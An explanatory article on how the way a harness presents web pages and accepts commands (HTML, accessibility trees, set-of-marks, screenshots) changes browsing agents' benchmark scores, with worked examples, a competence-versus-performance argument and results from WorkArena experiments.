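# How the Observation Interface Changes What a Browsing Agent Appears Able to Do

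## What a browsing agent is shown and how it acts

A browsing agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser. A person writes an instruction, such as "order two boxes of toner" or "mark the invoice emails as read", and the model clicks, types and scrolls through a site until it judges the task complete. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for checking the outcome. They report a success rate, which is the share of tasks a model completes under a stated set-up.

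A language model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to use a browser. The harness turns the current page into something the model can read, turns the model's reply into mouse and keyboard events, keeps the history of the run and stops it at the end. The observation interface is the form in which the model receives a page, including any filters, size limits and resolution. The action interface is the set of commands the model may give and the way they refer to things on the page. Evaluators choose both, and their choices vary between benchmarks. A success rate measures a model and a harness together, so anyone who wants to read it as a fact about the model has to know what the harness showed the model.

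### The loop

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, an open-source environment for web agents that runs the Chromium browser and controls it with Playwright, a browser automation library. At each step, the harness reads the page and writes it into a prompt, along with the instruction and usually some record of earlier steps. The model replies with a command, such as `click('a51')`. Playwright carries out the command, and the harness reads the page again. If the click fails because its target is hidden or deactivated, Playwright raises an error, and BrowserGym passes the error text to the model with the next page instead of ending the run.

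*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts without access to the full state of its surroundings. At step t, the browser and the server behind it are in some state sₜ, but the model receives only an observation oₜ = Ω(sₜ). The observation function Ω is the observation interface. The model picks an action aₜ based on the instruction, oₜ and whatever history the harness has kept. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ), and the model receives oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁). The model has to guess whatever Ω leaves out or discover it by acting.

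The loop ends when the model gives a closing command or reaches a limit. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps and counted anything longer as a failure. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) allowed 40 actions and 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the model, and then scored whatever state the website was in.

Harnesses also differ in how much of a run's history they keep. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the model only the latest page and the model's own earlier replies, because old pages can overflow the model's input or confuse it. The text harness of Yin and colleagues limits the input to 26,000 tokens (word fragments). When a run would exceed that limit, the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts.

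### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks supply much of the evidence on interfaces.

- WebArena: Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote 812 tasks on self-hosted, working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and check whether the agent achieved the result, whatever route it took.
- VisualWebArena: Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, extended this framework with 910 tasks on classified-advertisement, shopping and forum sites, all of which require an understanding of what the page looks like.
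- WorkArena: *WorkArena* (2024) covers office chores, such as filling in forms and sorting lists, on the business platform ServiceNow. Its first level, L1, has 330 tasks, ten variants each of 33 types.
- Online-Mind2Web sends agents to the live internet, where, as Ishmam and Marino point out, sites change in ways that no experimenter controls.
- OSWorld: *OSWorld* (2024) tests the use of a whole desktop computer. The browser is one program among several, so an OSWorld score is not a measure of browsing alone.

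### One page in four forms

A small invented page is enough to compare the interfaces. Its form has one field, labelled "Email address", and a Save button that stays disabled until the field holds a valid address. A cookie notice over the form covers most of the button. A person would dismiss the notice, type the address and press Save.

In raw HTML the page looks roughly like this:

```html
<h1 bid="a1">Your profile</h1>
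<form bid="a2">
  <label bid="a8" for="email">Email address</label>
  <input bid="a3" id="email" type="email">
  <button bid="a4" class="btn btn-lg" disabled>Save</button>
</form>
<div bid="a5" role="dialog" aria-label="Cookie notice"
     style="position: fixed; top: 180px; left: 60px; z-index: 1000">
  <p bid="a6">This site uses cookies.</p>
  <button bid="a7">Accept</button>
</div>
```

The browser represents a loaded page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM). Raw HTML is that tree written out as text. BrowserGym fetches the DOM through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the browser's interface for debugging tools. BrowserGym also adds the `bid` attributes, which are not part of the original website, to give every element a unique name. The model uses these names to act. For example, `click('a7')` presses Accept, and `fill('a3', 'ann@example.org')` types the address.

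A careful reader can work out the whole situation from this text, which includes the word `disabled` and the `z-index`, a number that determines which of two overlapping elements lies on top. But the reader has to infer that the notice covers the button, because the text doesn't state it. On many real sites, the positions and stacking order are in a separate style sheet, so the HTML alone doesn't include them. Enomoto and colleagues supplied styling information along with their HTML, so their input was richer than the HTML in some other studies. Even with styling information, HTML doesn't show what an image depicts.

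The accessibility tree is the reduced tree that browsers build for screen readers and other assistive software. Each line gives a role, a name and any states worth announcing:

```
RootWebArea "Your profile"
  [a1] heading "Your profile"
  StaticText "Email address"
  [a3] textbox "Email address"
  [a4] button "Save" disabled
    StaticText "Save"
  [a5] dialog "Cookie notice"
    StaticText "This site uses cookies."
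    [a7] button "Accept"
      StaticText "Accept"
```

The agent uses the same commands as with HTML, but the accessibility tree omits class names, styling and geometry. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) singles out the loss of geometry. The tree lists a dialog alongside the elements behind it, so an agent may pick an element it cannot reach. In the example, a model might try `click('a4')`. Enomoto and colleagues sorted failed commands by their error messages, and their categories cover both ways this click could fail: "not enabled" if the element is disabled, and "intercepted" if an overlapping element catches the click.

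A screenshot with set-of-marks is a picture of the page on which software has drawn a numbered box around each interactive element. In a text sketch:

```
Your profile

Email address
+-1----------------------------------+
|                                    |
+------------------------------------+
+-2--+-------------------------------+
| Sa | This site uses cookies.       |
+----|                  +-3--------+ |
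     |                  |  Accept  | |
     |                  +----------+ |
     +-------------------------------+
```

Now the overlap is plain to see, and the model presses Accept by naming element 3. The disabled state has shrunk to a shade of grey, and the button's label to its first two letters. Koh and colleagues produce the boxes with a script that runs in the page and labels every element that it counts as interactable. (Whether a disabled button counts is up to the script.)

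Other benchmarks get the marks differently. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software, takes them from a filtered accessibility tree and sends the model the tree's text along with the picture. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) takes them either from the Windows counterpart of the tree or from detectors that look only at pixels. The choice matters because any element missing from the source, such as one the accessibility tree omits, gets no number. A model restricted to numbers then cannot click on that element, even when it is in full view.

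A plain screenshot leaves the boxes out:

```
Your profile

Email address
[                                    ]
     +-------------------------------+
[ Sa | This site uses cookies.       |
     |                   [ Accept ]  |
     +-------------------------------+
```

In pixel-level computer use, the model gives a position, such as `mouse_click(410, 232)`, and typing goes to whichever element has the focus. This requires grounding in the strict sense, turning "press Accept" into a point on the screen, while the other interfaces require only a choice from a list. Zhou and colleagues note that element numbers turn the selection of a target into an n-way classification problem. With coordinates, the model can be right about what to press and still miss it, and image size and scaling contribute to such misses. Yin and colleagues, for instance, used a different window size for each model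 family, and asked some models for pixels and others for positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000.

Koh and colleagues preferred element numbers in early 2024 because many leading models had not been explicitly trained to point so precisely, and they wanted to test high-level reasoning. Some newer benchmarks rely on screenshots instead. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses screenshots alone for its main results because every platform can supply them, while not every application exposes clean structured data. It is also common to combine observation forms. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an adaptive attacker, offers three observation forms derived from VisualWebArena, but all its reported experiments use an accessibility tree plus a screenshot, with actions specified by element number.

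How hard a page is for a model can depend on the form in which the model receives it. Ishmam and Marino rebuilt three websites in six versions from different eras of web design. The oldest versions are awkward to look at, with search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. But their HTML and accessibility trees tend to be simpler than those of modern pages.

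Switching an agent from text to screenshots often changes more than the format of the page. In the text harness of Yin and colleagues, the model receives its last action, any error message and the page's address at every step. Their screenshot-only harness logs these fields but does not show them to the model. On the invented page, a text agent that presses the disabled Save button should get an error message. A screenshot agent that presses the visible edge of the same button gets another screenshot, probably identical to the previous one.

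The agents also use different commands. The text agent can fill in a named field with one `fill` command, while the screenshot agent needs one action to click on the field and another to type. A form with ten fields therefore takes the text agent ten commands and the screenshot agent at least twenty, though both are limited to 40 actions per run. That limit stopped the text agents in only 27 of 3,114 runs in each condition, but the count does not cover the screenshot agents. A comparison between these two harnesses therefore reflects differences in both what the agents are shown and the commands they use.

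### Accessibility trees are a family of formats

Two harnesses that both supply "an accessibility tree" can give the model quite different text. BrowserGym provides the tree almost as the browser produced it, along with a basic conversion to text, and leaves filtering to the agent's developer.

The harness of Yin and colleagues applies four rules to the nodes on a page. The first labels the nodes that respond to clicks, and the second labels each node as visible or not. The third removes every node that the software computes to be invisible, which they describe as off-screen, hidden by the page's styling, or covered. The fourth removes every node without an element identifier, so that the model cannot name a target that the harness would be unable to find.

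Under these rules, the Save button on the invented page disappears from the tree if the software detects that the cookie notice covers it. The model then receives a description of a form with a field but no way to submit it. The software may not detect the overlap, however. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent tries to press a search button behind an auto-complete menu, so covered elements do reach the model in some set-ups.

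The rule about identifiers could also remove useful text, because ordinary text often has no identifier, as with the sentence about cookies in the tree above. In Yin and colleagues' sample observation, prices and ratings do have identifiers, so the rule would keep them. The plain tree doesn't show that a dialog is blocking the page, but Yin and colleagues mark such dialogs with a special tag, and their instructions explain the tag and tell the model to deal with these dialogs first.

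The paper labels this format loosely. Its main text describes the text agents as reading a serialized DOM, but its appendix describes a flattened accessibility tree. Anyone reproducing the result would need the appendix.

Desktop trees need heavier filtering. According to *OSWorld*, the unfiltered tree of a desktop usually exceeds a million tokens when written as XML, so its harness keeps only nodes that pass a series of tests. A node must have a tag from a fixed list, at least one of a name, text or an image, a size above zero, and a position on the screen. It must also be visible and either enabled, editable, expandable or checkable. A disabled Save button has none of the last four properties, so the harness drops it if the rule works as written. One harness would then list the button as disabled while another would not list it at all, giving a model different information about why it cannot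 save.

Desktop trees also include many nodes unrelated to the page. One capture of a Reddit page in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has 2,730 nodes, of which 448 belong to the page and 2,282 to the desktop and the browser's own controls. Operating systems use different accessibility software to build the tree, as *OS-Omni* notes, so the same program may produce different trees on two machines.

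Other researchers alter the tree in order to improve it, and their repairs are a fair guide to what the default loses:

- *Region4Web* (2026) reports that BrowserGym's conversion removes containers that have no properties of their own, which can flatten grouped content into one long list of siblings. It keeps a container when at least two of its branches hold something visible. Where an image or link has no name, it adds the address of the image or of the link's destination, so that an icon is more than an empty line.
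- *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) deletes a text node when its parent's name already contains the same words. On the invented page the lines that repeat "Save" and "Accept" would go. Paragraphs and headings are exempt, because there the text node may be the main carrier of the content.
- *A11y-Compressor* looks for dialogs by their tags and by words such as "cookie" and "accept", and separates them from the elements behind them. It would probably catch the notice on the invented page, though a rule built on keywords might miss a dialog with unusual wording.

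### How much text the model has to read

The main reason for all this trimming is length. Enomoto and colleagues measured the average input per step for GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, on WorkArena L1:

| What the model receives | Average input tokens per step |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 7,446 |
| HTML | 56,653 |

On average, the HTML is more than eight times as long as the tree, while the screenshot adds only some 700 tokens. HTML pages on WorkArena vary widely, from about 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Including the trees of the last four steps raises the average input to 26,184 tokens, and including the last nine raises it to 39,011. If the harness keeps only what changed from one step to the next, the total with nine steps of history is 13,670 tokens.

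Early models could not accept HTML of this length, so designers began reducing it. Models that accept a million tokens have removed that obstacle, but reduction is still the dominant practice, and Enomoto and colleagues found that whether it helps or harms depends on the model. Harness settings can also require reduction. Yin and colleagues set a budget of 26,000 tokens, which would not hold half of an average WorkArena page in HTML, so a harness with that budget rules out raw HTML on such a site before any model has been tested on it.

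## Why a failed test may not show a missing ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can compute, from performance, what it does when tested. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in nested clauses probably knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare machines with people need this distinction and had mostly neglected it.

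His examples come from work on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hands. They timed infants' gaze during puppet shows and found that the infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers don't start to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their failure to speak.

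Machines face constraints of this sort on both input and output. Firestone discusses image classifiers that confidently label patterns of noise as "crossword puzzle". The mistake looks less bizarre given that the classifier could only answer with a label from a fixed list. When he and a colleague made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. A browsing agent that can act only by naming a numbered element is similarly constrained. If the right target has no number, choosing a wrong element reveals little about how well the agent understood the page.

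In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence for language models without reference to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers routinely question whether a model's success reflects real competence, but seldom question whether its failure reflects a real lack of it. They call the mistake of always reading a failure as a missing competence "auxiliary oversight".

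### Demands that are not part of the ability

An auxiliary demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) give an arithmetic example in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the same sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because the person or model must also interpret a story. A test with fewer auxiliary demands therefore measures arithmetic more directly, but it isn't necessarily easier.

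Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. For grammar, the demanding version asked the model in words which of two sentences was more correct, while the less demanding version checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. For analogies, the model had to either produce the answer or just rank the correct answer above the alternatives. The demanding versions generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. Within the training of a single model, the less demanding test also revealed an ability earlier.

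The interaction between model size and test method was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar (the last only narrowly, at p = 0.046), but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one model family, Pythia, the gap between test methods changed little with size. All 13 models tested were base models without fine-tuning, and none of the tasks involved a browser. The result supports the hypothesis that a demanding interface exaggerates the difference between weak and strong browsing agents, but can't establish it.

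To apply this idea to a browser, an evaluator must decide which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Converting "press Submit" into screen coordinates is auxiliary if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can follow a company's procedure for ordering laptops, but it is part of the ability if the claim is that the model can operate any program a person can. A failed click therefore counts against that broader claim but is almost no evidence about whether the model can follow the procedure.

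A harness can also limit how much a model computes before it acts. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as a separate kind of auxiliary factor, since the same model may fail a problem when limited to a few "thinking" tokens and solve it when allowed more.

### When two pages look the same

Some failures would happen to any model, however capable, because the interface removes the information needed to choose the right action. Suppose the task is to cancel whichever of two invoices is overdue. The page marks the overdue invoice with a red dot, but the accessibility tree omits the dot. The state in which the first invoice is overdue, s₁, and the state in which the second is overdue, s₂, therefore give the same observation, o = Ω(s₁) = Ω(s₂).

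Let C(s) be the set of correct actions in state s, and let π(a | o) be the probability that the model chooses action a after seeing o. The model sees the same thing in both states, so it must use the same probabilities in both. If the states are equally likely, its chance of success is

½ · π(C(s₁) | o) + ½ · π(C(s₂) | o) ≤ ½,

where π(C(s) | o) is the total probability the model gives to the actions in C(s). The two sets have no action in common, so these totals add up to at most 1, and half of that is ½. Nothing about the model's intelligence enters the calculation. With k equally likely states that each need a different action, the limit is 1/k.

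Machine learning researchers have long known this problem by names such as "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state". The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot looking for a printer. When it leaves an office, it may reach either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. If it treats them as one place, it cannot behave optimally. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that even perfect knowledge of the best policy doesn't help an agent that cannot tell which state it is in.

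Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that a model can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the states that could have produced it share at least one valid action. A missing detail therefore limits the model only when no single action is valid in all the possible states. On the earlier page with the cookie notice, the tree doesn't show whether the notice covers the Save button or sits at the foot of the page. Pressing Accept first is safe either way, so a model that does this can succeed without knowing where the notice is.

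The states also may not be equally likely. If the first invoice is overdue in nine cases out of ten, a model that always cancels the first will score 90% without seeing the dot, and you can't tell from the score that the information was missing.

Heng tested the argument on 40 tasks in which three teams commit, revert and reapply changes to a shared setting. When the last event was missing from the log, three different histories looked identical. A language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see that event. Without it, the model solved between 12 and 17, where guessing would give about 13, and longer reasoning, extra reviewer roles and majority votes did not significantly improve on chance. Adding one sentence that described the event brought the score back to 40. Heng designed the tasks to meet the theorem's condition, so the failures were expected, but they show that one missing fact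 can make a capable model look incapable.

Interfaces that people use have comparable gaps. *WebOperator* (2025) reports that the standard accessibility tree leaves out JavaScript pop-up alerts, which may contain an error message or a request for confirmation. Its harness adds them to the tree. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes two versions of the tree, and the simpler one drops attributes such as `required`. An agent that reads the simpler version might not know which form fields it must fill in unless the labels mark them, for example with an asterisk.

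An agent can escape the limit by acting to get more information. On the invoice page, it could open each invoice and read the due date. By Heng's theorem for tools, such queries remove the limit exactly when some sequence of them splits the look-alike states into groups that each share a valid action. The standard textbook example is the Tiger problem, described in the documentation of a solver package on R-universe. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent may open a door or take a small penalty to listen, and listening gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. Without listening, the agent picks the treasure half the time. After one report it can be right 85% of the time, and two independent reports that agree raise this to about 97%. In a browser, gathering information takes steps, so a tight cap on steps can bring back a limit that exploration would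 otherwise remove.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that WebArena agents see only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page, and have to infer the rest of the site's state from their history. Two pages that look the same may have followed different earlier pages. If the harness deletes those earlier pages, the agent may be unable to tell the two states apart, unless the model wrote down the relevant detail in a reply that the harness keeps.

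The action interface can lower the highest possible score even further. If none of the available commands is correct in the current state, perhaps because the only useful button has no identifier, every model scores zero on that task.

### Why more information can still hurt

If the model were an ideal reasoner, evaluators should always give it as much information as possible, as the indistinguishable-states argument might suggest. One observation is richer than another if the second can be computed from the first. For example, a prompt with both an accessibility tree and a screenshot is richer than one with only the tree. An ideal reasoner given the richer observation can still use any strategy that works with the poorer one, by computing the poorer observation and ignoring everything else, so its best achievable success rate cannot fall.

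Decision theorists have a more general version of this result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, recounts that L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. The proof assumes that looking takes no resources and doesn't itself change the outcome. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

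Language models don't meet the first assumption, because they have to process every extra token. *Thinking vs. Doing* notes that its richer tree is much longer than the simple one, which makes it harder to train an agent on. In one experiment by Enomoto and colleagues, raw HTML raised the scores of most of the stronger models and lowered those of most of the weaker ones. This resembles Hu and Frank's demand gap, with page length as the auxiliary demand. A model that does worse with a richer observation is weak at reading long inputs, but it still has whatever ability it showed with the shorter observation.

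The theory also leaves many pairs of interfaces unranked. A screenshot shows colours and overlaps that a tree omits, while the tree may list states and off-screen elements that the screenshot lacks. Neither can be computed from the other, so even an ideal reasoner might do better with the screenshot on one task and the tree on another.

### How small errors add up

A web task usually takes many steps, so a small difference in accuracy at each step can become a large difference in the final score. If a task has n necessary steps and a single error ruins the run, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, has a pⁿ chance of success.

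| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 98% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 4% |

Enomoto and colleagues set a limit of fifteen steps. Over fifteen steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 74% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 21%. An interface that causes one extra misplaced click in every dozen or so could account for the whole difference. Someone who saw only the final scores might easily conclude that the second model doesn't understand the tasks.

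The number of steps can also depend on the action interface. The ten-field form from earlier takes a text agent ten commands and a screenshot agent at least twenty. At 98% reliability per command, ten extra commands alone lower the success rate from 82% to 67%.

The formula ignores that real agents can recover from some errors. Suppose a task needs ten correct actions, the limit is 15, and a failed action only uses up a step. If the model notices each failure and tries again with the same 90% reliability, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, compared with 35% without any recovery. So reporting failed clicks to the agent could help far more than making them slightly rarer. But some errors, such as sending an order to the wrong address, cannot be undone. An agent that misreads a page may also misread it the same way on every attempt, and then extra steps don't help.

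The independence assumption can also fail when the interface leaves out an essential button. If this happens on one task in five, the success rate cannot exceed 80%, even for a model that is perfect at every other step. For 15-step tasks, an evaluator who converted that 80% into an average reliability would get about 98.5% per step, which does not describe any of the actual runs.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

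Let S(M, h) be the success rate of model M with harness h, and let A(M) be the best rate the model could reach with any harness from some agreed set. Then

S(M, h) ≤ A(M) for every h in the set.

If a model has a 60% success rate with one interface, it can therefore reach at least 60%. A 5% success rate is evidence only about the model with the interface tested, so an evaluator who concludes that A(M) is low needs a reason to think that the other interfaces in the set would do no better.

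A failed test can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. A model without it would always fail, and a model with it would fail 60% of the time because of an awkward interface. One failed run lowers the evaluator's probability that the model has the ability to 37.5%, and five independent failures lower it to about 7%. But if the interface always omits a button that the task requires, a capable model also fails every time, so the evaluator should remain at 50% even after a hundred failures.

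There is always some untried interface to blame for a model's failure, but each such explanation can be tested. If the model had trouble pointing, its score should rise once it can name elements instead. If a dialog was missing from the tree, the score should rise once the dialog appears there. When the score doesn't rise, that explanation has failed, and as the ordinary explanations are ruled out, the case that the model lacks the ability gets stronger, though it is never proven. Firestone describes such a case from computer vision, in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. The pictures were plain, and humans and machines had the same two possible answers. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that this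 difference was probably a deep one, but allowed that a more favourable test might yet overturn that conclusion.

### Where the lower bound weakens

The inequality concerns true success rates, but evaluators only have estimates. If they try several set-ups and report the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because choosing the highest score favors set-ups that got lucky. Suppose five interfaces all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 tasks, treating every task as an independent coin toss. Each score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the five will be about 56% on average, with the extra 6 points due entirely to chance. Testing the winning interface again on fresh tasks removes this bias.

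Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds has a stronger effect. On the invoice page, a model that cannot see the red dot and picks at random will be right at least once in five fresh attempts about 97% of the time. It would be a mistake to report that 97% as an ability to identify overdue invoices. Millière and Rathkopf's example of success without competence is a student who cheats, but repeated guessing can also produce such success.

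The second weakness is that an interface may complete part of the task for the model. With set-of-marks, other software has already found and numbered the interactive elements, and the model only has to choose a number. If there are twenty numbered elements, a random choice is right 5% of the time. On a plain screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a random click lands on a button of 100 by 30 pixels about 0.3% of the time. Success with set-of-marks therefore shows that the model can pick the right element from a list, but not that it could have found the element on the screen.

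Hu and Frank distinguish a purer test from an easier one. Naming an unlabelled icon removes an obstacle to understanding the page, but the model must still choose what to press. A harness that highlighted the correct button at every step would also remove that choice, and a perfect score would show only that the model can follow a highlight. Most real interfaces fall between these two, including the harness of Yin and colleagues, which tags blocking dialogs and instructs the model to deal with them first. An agent that closes a dialog in that harness has followed an instruction, and may or may not have realised without it that the dialog was in the way.

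Whether the help should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to run its agent with the same element detector can include the detector's contribution. Someone assessing what a malicious user could do with a model should include it too, if the software is freely available. A claim about the model's own ability to read a screen has to leave it out. Evaluators disagree about which interface should be standard, but in each of these cases the lower bound applies to the model together with the software that helped it.

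## Experiments that change the text format

The most direct way to measure an interface's effect is to give a model the same tasks twice and change only the description of the page. Enomoto and colleagues at NEC did this with eleven models on the 330 office tasks of WorkArena L1. Each model read the page as an accessibility tree in one condition and as HTML with styling information in the other. In both, it had 15 steps per task and chose which page element to act on by giving its number. The team also ran four of the models at both a low and a high thinking budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

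| Model and thinking budget | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
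| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

The first six rows are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last four are models anyone can download, from OpenAI and Meta. Enomoto and colleagues treat "proprietary" as a stand-in for "more capable", and conclude that capable models do better with HTML and weaker ones with the tree. This stand-in is rough, since the proprietary o3-mini, an older and smaller model, did worse with HTML, while one small open Qwen model gained 2.8 points.

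### Two models that look equal

With the tree, Gemini 2.5 Flash at its large budget completes 45.5% of the tasks and gpt-oss-20b at its high setting completes 46.4%, a difference of three tasks out of 330. With HTML, they complete 56.7% and 27.6%, a difference of 29 points. An evaluator who tested with only one format would report that the agents are equally good if it was the tree, or that Gemini is twice as good if it was HTML.

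The 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 330 tasks were independent, the gap's standard error would be just under 4 points. They aren't, because they are ten variants each of 33 types. But even if each type counted as a single task, the standard error would be about 12 points, less than half the gap.

Neither gap is a good measure of how much the two models' abilities differ. By the lower-bound argument from the previous section, these tests show that Gemini can reach at least about 57% and gpt-oss-20b at least about 46%. Those bounds are 10 points apart.

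Comparing scores from different interfaces is also misleading. GPT-5.1 at its high setting leads Gemini by 10 points when both models read trees and by 17 when both read HTML. But the two models look about equal when Gemini's score with HTML (56.7%) is compared with GPT-5.1's score with the tree (55.8%).

### Thinking budget

A larger thinking budget roughly doubled the gain from HTML, from 8.8 to 17.5 points for GPT-5.1 and from 6.0 to 11.2 points for Gemini. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more thinking helps a model use a detailed observation.

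The gpt-oss models don't fit this as well. Switching from the tree to HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 1.8 points at its low setting and 18.8 at its high setting, because the extra thinking had raised its score by 26 points with the tree and 9 with HTML. For gpt-oss-120b the loss was about 8 or 9 points at either setting. A narrower reading fits the four models better, which is that extra thinking added more points in the format a model already did better with, except for gpt-oss-120b, which gained about equally in both.

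An evaluator who tried to save money by testing both formats on gpt-oss-20b only at its low setting would get scores of 20.0% and 18.2%, and might conclude that the format makes no difference to this model.

### Tags or indentation

The main comparison changed the notation as well as the information. The tree was an indented outline, while the HTML had opening and closing tags. If models saw a lot of tagged text in training, the tags alone might explain the gains. Enomoto and colleagues therefore also wrote the trees with tags and the HTML with indentation, and tested four models on these versions.

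When the tree and the HTML are both written with tags, GPT-5.1 scores 60.0% with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, a gain of 13.3 points. About a quarter of the original 17.5-point gain therefore came from the notation. When both are written with indentation, Gemini gains only 2.7 points from HTML, or nine tasks, which could easily be chance. The two gpt-oss models did worse with HTML in either notation.

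Notation alone had a large effect. With the same page content, gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% of the tasks with tagged HTML and 14.8% with indented HTML.

The comparison between Gemini and gpt-oss-20b still holds when everything is indented. The two models score about the same with the tree, but with HTML Gemini scores 48.2% and gpt-oss-20b scores 14.8%.

### Which tasks changed

Most of the gains come from tasks that involve filtering a list, sorting a list, or reading a chart. With HTML, GPT-5.1 at its high setting completed 29 more of the 60 filtering tasks, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks, and 10 more of the 40 chart-reading tasks, but 6 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. Enomoto and colleagues report each category's contribution in points of the overall score, which are converted to tasks here by multiplying by 330.

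Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48 more tasks with HTML than with the tree, and 39 of those were filtering tasks. Since there are only 60 filtering tasks, it must have completed at most 21 with the tree and at least 39 with HTML. An evaluator who saw only the tree results might well conclude that the model cannot reliably filter a list.

The losses also varied by task type. gpt-oss-20b completed 37 fewer of the 90 service-catalogue ordering tasks and 18 fewer of the form-filling tasks.

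The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If WorkArena had no filtering or sorting tasks, GPT-5.1's gain would be 7 tasks out of 210, or about 3 points. All 330 tasks also run on one platform, and Enomoto and colleagues say they have not verified the result on other sites.

### Commands that the browser refused

To find out why the formats differ, the team counted the commands that failed in the browser, excluding network faults and timeouts. The count covered GPT-5.1 and Gemini at both budgets and gpt-oss-20b at its high setting. When HTML replaced the tree, failures fell for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but rose for gpt-oss-20b.

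Some commands failed because the model had invented an element number. With HTML, these errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b and for Gemini at its small budget, but they barely rose for GPT-5.1 and stayed low for Gemini at its large budget. Element numbers are presumably harder to track in a much longer page, and thinking may give the model a chance to check them. But other factors must also affect the scores, because Gemini at its small budget still scored 6 points higher with HTML.

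Other clicks failed because something covered the target, as the cookie notice covers the Save button in the earlier example. These errors became rarer for every model, especially the stronger ones. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the models used the `z-index` values in the HTML to work out which element was on top. They did not repeat the test with those values removed, so this is still a hypothesis. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors may have become rarer because the model named more elements that don't exist, which left fewer clicks that could be blocked.

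The counts also leave out commands that worked but were wrong, such as sorting by the wrong column. The browser accepts those without complaint.

### Earlier pages

A harness can also add text by repeating pages from earlier in the run. Enomoto and colleagues used the accessibility tree throughout and tested nine model configurations with no earlier pages, the last four, the last nine in full, or the last nine as a record of what had changed at each step. Of the 27 scores with history, 26 were higher than the same model's score without it, and the other was 0.3 points lower.

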